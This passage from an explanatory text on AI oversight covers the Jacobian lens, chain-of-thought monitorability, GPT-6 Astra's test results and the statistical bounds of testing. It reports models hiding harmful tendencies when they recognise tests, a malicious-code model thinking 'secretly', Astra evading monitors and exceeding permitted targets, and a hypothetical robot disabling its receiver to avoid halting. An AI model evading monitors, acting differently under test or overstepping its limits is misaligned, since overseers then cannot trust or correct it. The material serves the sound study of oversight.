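A policy has no objective or written plan for an overseer to read, so the overseer has to look inside the network or test what it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the most useful recent method for looking inside language models, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns the numbers in a middle layer into a list of words that the model is ready to output, though it may never do so.

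Let *h* be the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token *t*. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* would affect the numbers in the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

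The model itself uses the matrix *W*_U to turn its final numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts shows what the numbers tend to make the model output, rather than how the model is using them in one particular text.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

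The patterns the lens can read make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. They typically account for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the model's representation of a concept. Yet swapping only this part put the new item in the top five in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping all the rest did so in 5 per cent. A small, readable part of the network therefore has most of the influence over the model's reports.

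Overseers could use the lens to find things that a model doesn't write. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". This is a step towards eliciting latent knowledge, because the method doesn't depend on the model answering questions honestly.

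But the lens can miss things that affect the model's behaviour. When the model continued a passage written in the past tense, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. An overseer therefore learns much less from seeing nothing suspicious than from seeing a word like "secretly", which is a good reason to investigate. The method also works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers.

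The lens shows concepts rather than a sequence of steps, so people can't yet use it to read a plan. It also needs a vocabulary, and a policy that outputs only motor commands doesn't have one. Outsiders can apply it to any language model whose parameters they have, and *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Swapping soccer for rugby changes one answer rather than a lasting goal. Researchers in the maze study went further and partly redirected a policy by editing the channels that tracked its target. To make a lasting change, engineers would normally retrain the policy. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* points out that they can then change the training data as well as the rewards, whereas Millidge thinks people can control only the reward function of a very powerful planner.

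### When a chain of thought counts as evidence

A reasoning model writes its plans in words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must hold for this text to help an overseer. The model must need to write out its reasoning to do difficult tasks. People must be able to read the text. The text must be faithful, meaning it reflects the computation behind the answer. A monitor, either a person or another model, must be able to recognise harmful behaviour from it. Finally, reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions does.

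A chain of thought can be unfaithful in several ways. The model may have settled on its answer before writing anything, as in the delivery-route example. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Or the model may need the extra passes that writing provides, even though the words don't reflect what those passes compute. Researchers test for this by altering the text and seeing whether the model does worse. The wording might also carry information that ordinary readers can't see. If it does, paraphrasing the text should hurt performance. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results for all these tests, because none of them detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

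The evidence is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research finding that text after the first 70 to 85 per cent of a chain of thought has less and less influence on the answer. The last 150 to 300 tokens of a 1,000-token chain might therefore come after the answer is in effect settled. But *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) concludes that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of the post-training method.

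Overseers can also ask a model what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from a large number of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive value a single question recovers. One stated probability recovered over 90 per cent for the best models, but much less for weak ones. A model can also report a belief correctly and still act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes cases in a simple grid world where a model chose to move in a blocked direction, yet correctly reported that it was blocked.

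Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor can also occur separately, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show with three open models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In a study of security flaws in code, they found internal representations that influenced the models' reasoning, but a monitor that had the reference answer did no better than one that always gave the most common verdict. In another study, they added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly recognised which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

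Monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even without fully understanding how the model works. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. They also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models. Each of the five conditions is covered by at least one company, but no company covers all five, and most of the results come from the companies' own private tests.

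### Shorter chains in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

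Astra scored below Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths. Much of the gap arose because Astra's chains were shorter, some nearly empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed at greater lengths. It remained in a few tests because changing the question shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse.

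Astra can also do much more without any chain of thought. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long as before. On such tasks, a reasoning model is effectively a policy that acts without writing out its reasoning, so the engineer loses the main advantage in the table's last column. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

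Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. A 60-layer network that ran its layers four times would take 240 sequential steps to produce one token, without writing any of them out as text. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all.

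Other companies report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though the company still finds the model's chain of thought legible and informative. The fifth condition may also become harder to meet. If models put less into their chains of thought and more into their actions, reading the chains will add less to what people can learn from watching the actions.

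### What tests can bound in advance

Testing is the main source of evidence about how a policy will behave, and testers can use the same methods on a reasoning model. OpenAI had Astra and Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. It found no cases of the most severe kind, in which an action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

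How much does a count of zero prove? If each task has an independent probability *p* of such an event, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 1 in 18,000 here. A model that did a million similar tasks a day could therefore do something of this kind 55 times a day without contradicting the test. Even that bound assumes that the monitor would recognise every case and that future tasks resemble the tested ones.

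A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of its own samples, depending on how much Astra reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If a policy writes no chain of thought, testers can't check it for signs of test awareness and would need something like the J-lens.

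Engineers can calculate some of a planner's behaviour in advance as well as sample it, at least when its world model is simple enough to read. Under the earlier rule, the delivery robot switches off its receiver once the supervisor halts more than 10 per cent of its runs. The change is abrupt, but the engineers could have calculated that threshold before they built the robot. With a learned world model, they would have to search for the threshold by running the planner in simulation at many halting rates, and the result would be only as accurate as the simulation.

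A small change in wording can have an equally large effect on a reasoning model. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the AI Security Institute found that Astra went beyond the permitted targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but testers needed about a thousand runs to learn the effect of one added restriction, and they would have to repeat the exercise for the next one.
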